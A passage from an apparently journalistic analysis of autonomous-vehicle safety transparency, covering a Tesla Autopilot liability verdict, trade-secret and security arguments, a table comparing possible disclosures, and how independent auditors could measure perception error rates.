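Secrecy can also determine who pays damages after a crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible because he had been reaching for his phone. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. According to The Washington Post, the plaintiffs had asked for data recorded at the time of the crash, Tesla had said it couldn't find them, and an expert working for the plaintiffs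 then recovered them from the car's computer. Most injured people can't afford such an expert. The same kind of data can also help a company or show that the driver was at fault.

### Trade secrets, security and misleading diagrams

Companies have strong reasons to keep model weights and raw data private. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a competitor who had Waymo's could skip years of work. Recordings of public streets contain faces and number plates. The arguments against publishing a miss rate are much weaker, because a competitor couldn't use it to copy the system.

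The security argument also depends on what a company would publish. Open weights help attackers, as the road patch that fooled openpilot showed, but they also help people looking for faults to repair. Keeping weights secret makes an attack harder but not impossible, as McAfee showed with a closed camera.

A better objection to disclosing a system's architecture is that the architecture predicts very little about safety. In Dongchedi's tests, cars with lidar did worse than cars without it. The BEVFusion network scored zero without lidar, even though its camera branch was separate. An architecture diagram helps an investigator guess where a system might fail, but it isn't a sufficient basis for buying or licensing a car.

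A company that has to publish every late detection has a reason not to look for them, and one that tests on easy streets will seem better than one that tests on hard ones. Any useful rule on publishing error rates would have to define what counts as a miss and specify who chooses the test scenes.

### Which disclosures would help most?

| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
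| Miles by month, city and software version | Whether crash rates changed after an update or in a new city | Few serious crashes per version |
| Crash narratives with detection times | Whether the car detected the other road user in time to stop | Nothing about near misses |
| Error rates by class, distance and condition | Where the car is likely to miss people, before anyone gets hurt | Companies can choose easy definitions and scenes |
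| Full safety case | Which assumptions the developer relies on, and why | Only experts can check it |
| Auditor access | Whether the company's own figures are right | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Architecture diagram | Which kinds of failure to look for | Almost nothing about how often they happen |

Mileage and narratives would be the easiest to obtain, because companies already have them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report standardised mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles separated, and forbid them to black out a whole narrative. They add that reading every narrative by hand will soon be impractical as fleets grow, so the forms should record more facts in fixed categories. Adding a field for the time of first detection would be a small change.

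Published error rates would add the most to what outsiders know about perception, provided that someone independent checks them. An auditor could pick random moments from each company's own driving, pay people to label every road user, and compare the labels with what the car had registered at the time. One shared set of recordings wouldn't work for every company, because a network trained for Waymo's 13 cameras and its lidars can't process data from Tesla's cameras. The company would keep its weights and video, and the auditor would publish the rates. Waymo has already let an outside auditor examine its remote-assistance programme.

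This approach also needs less data. Measuring any rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures, whether they are deaths or late detections. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths. If a car detects a child too late in one encounter in 1,000, the same number of late detections would take 96,000 encounters with children, which a large fleet may well have within weeks. The auditor would still have to find the late detections among them. Labelling that many scenes by hand would be slow, so a larger network would probably have to pick out the doubtful ones first. That network could miss the same children as the car, so people would also need to label a random sample of the rest.
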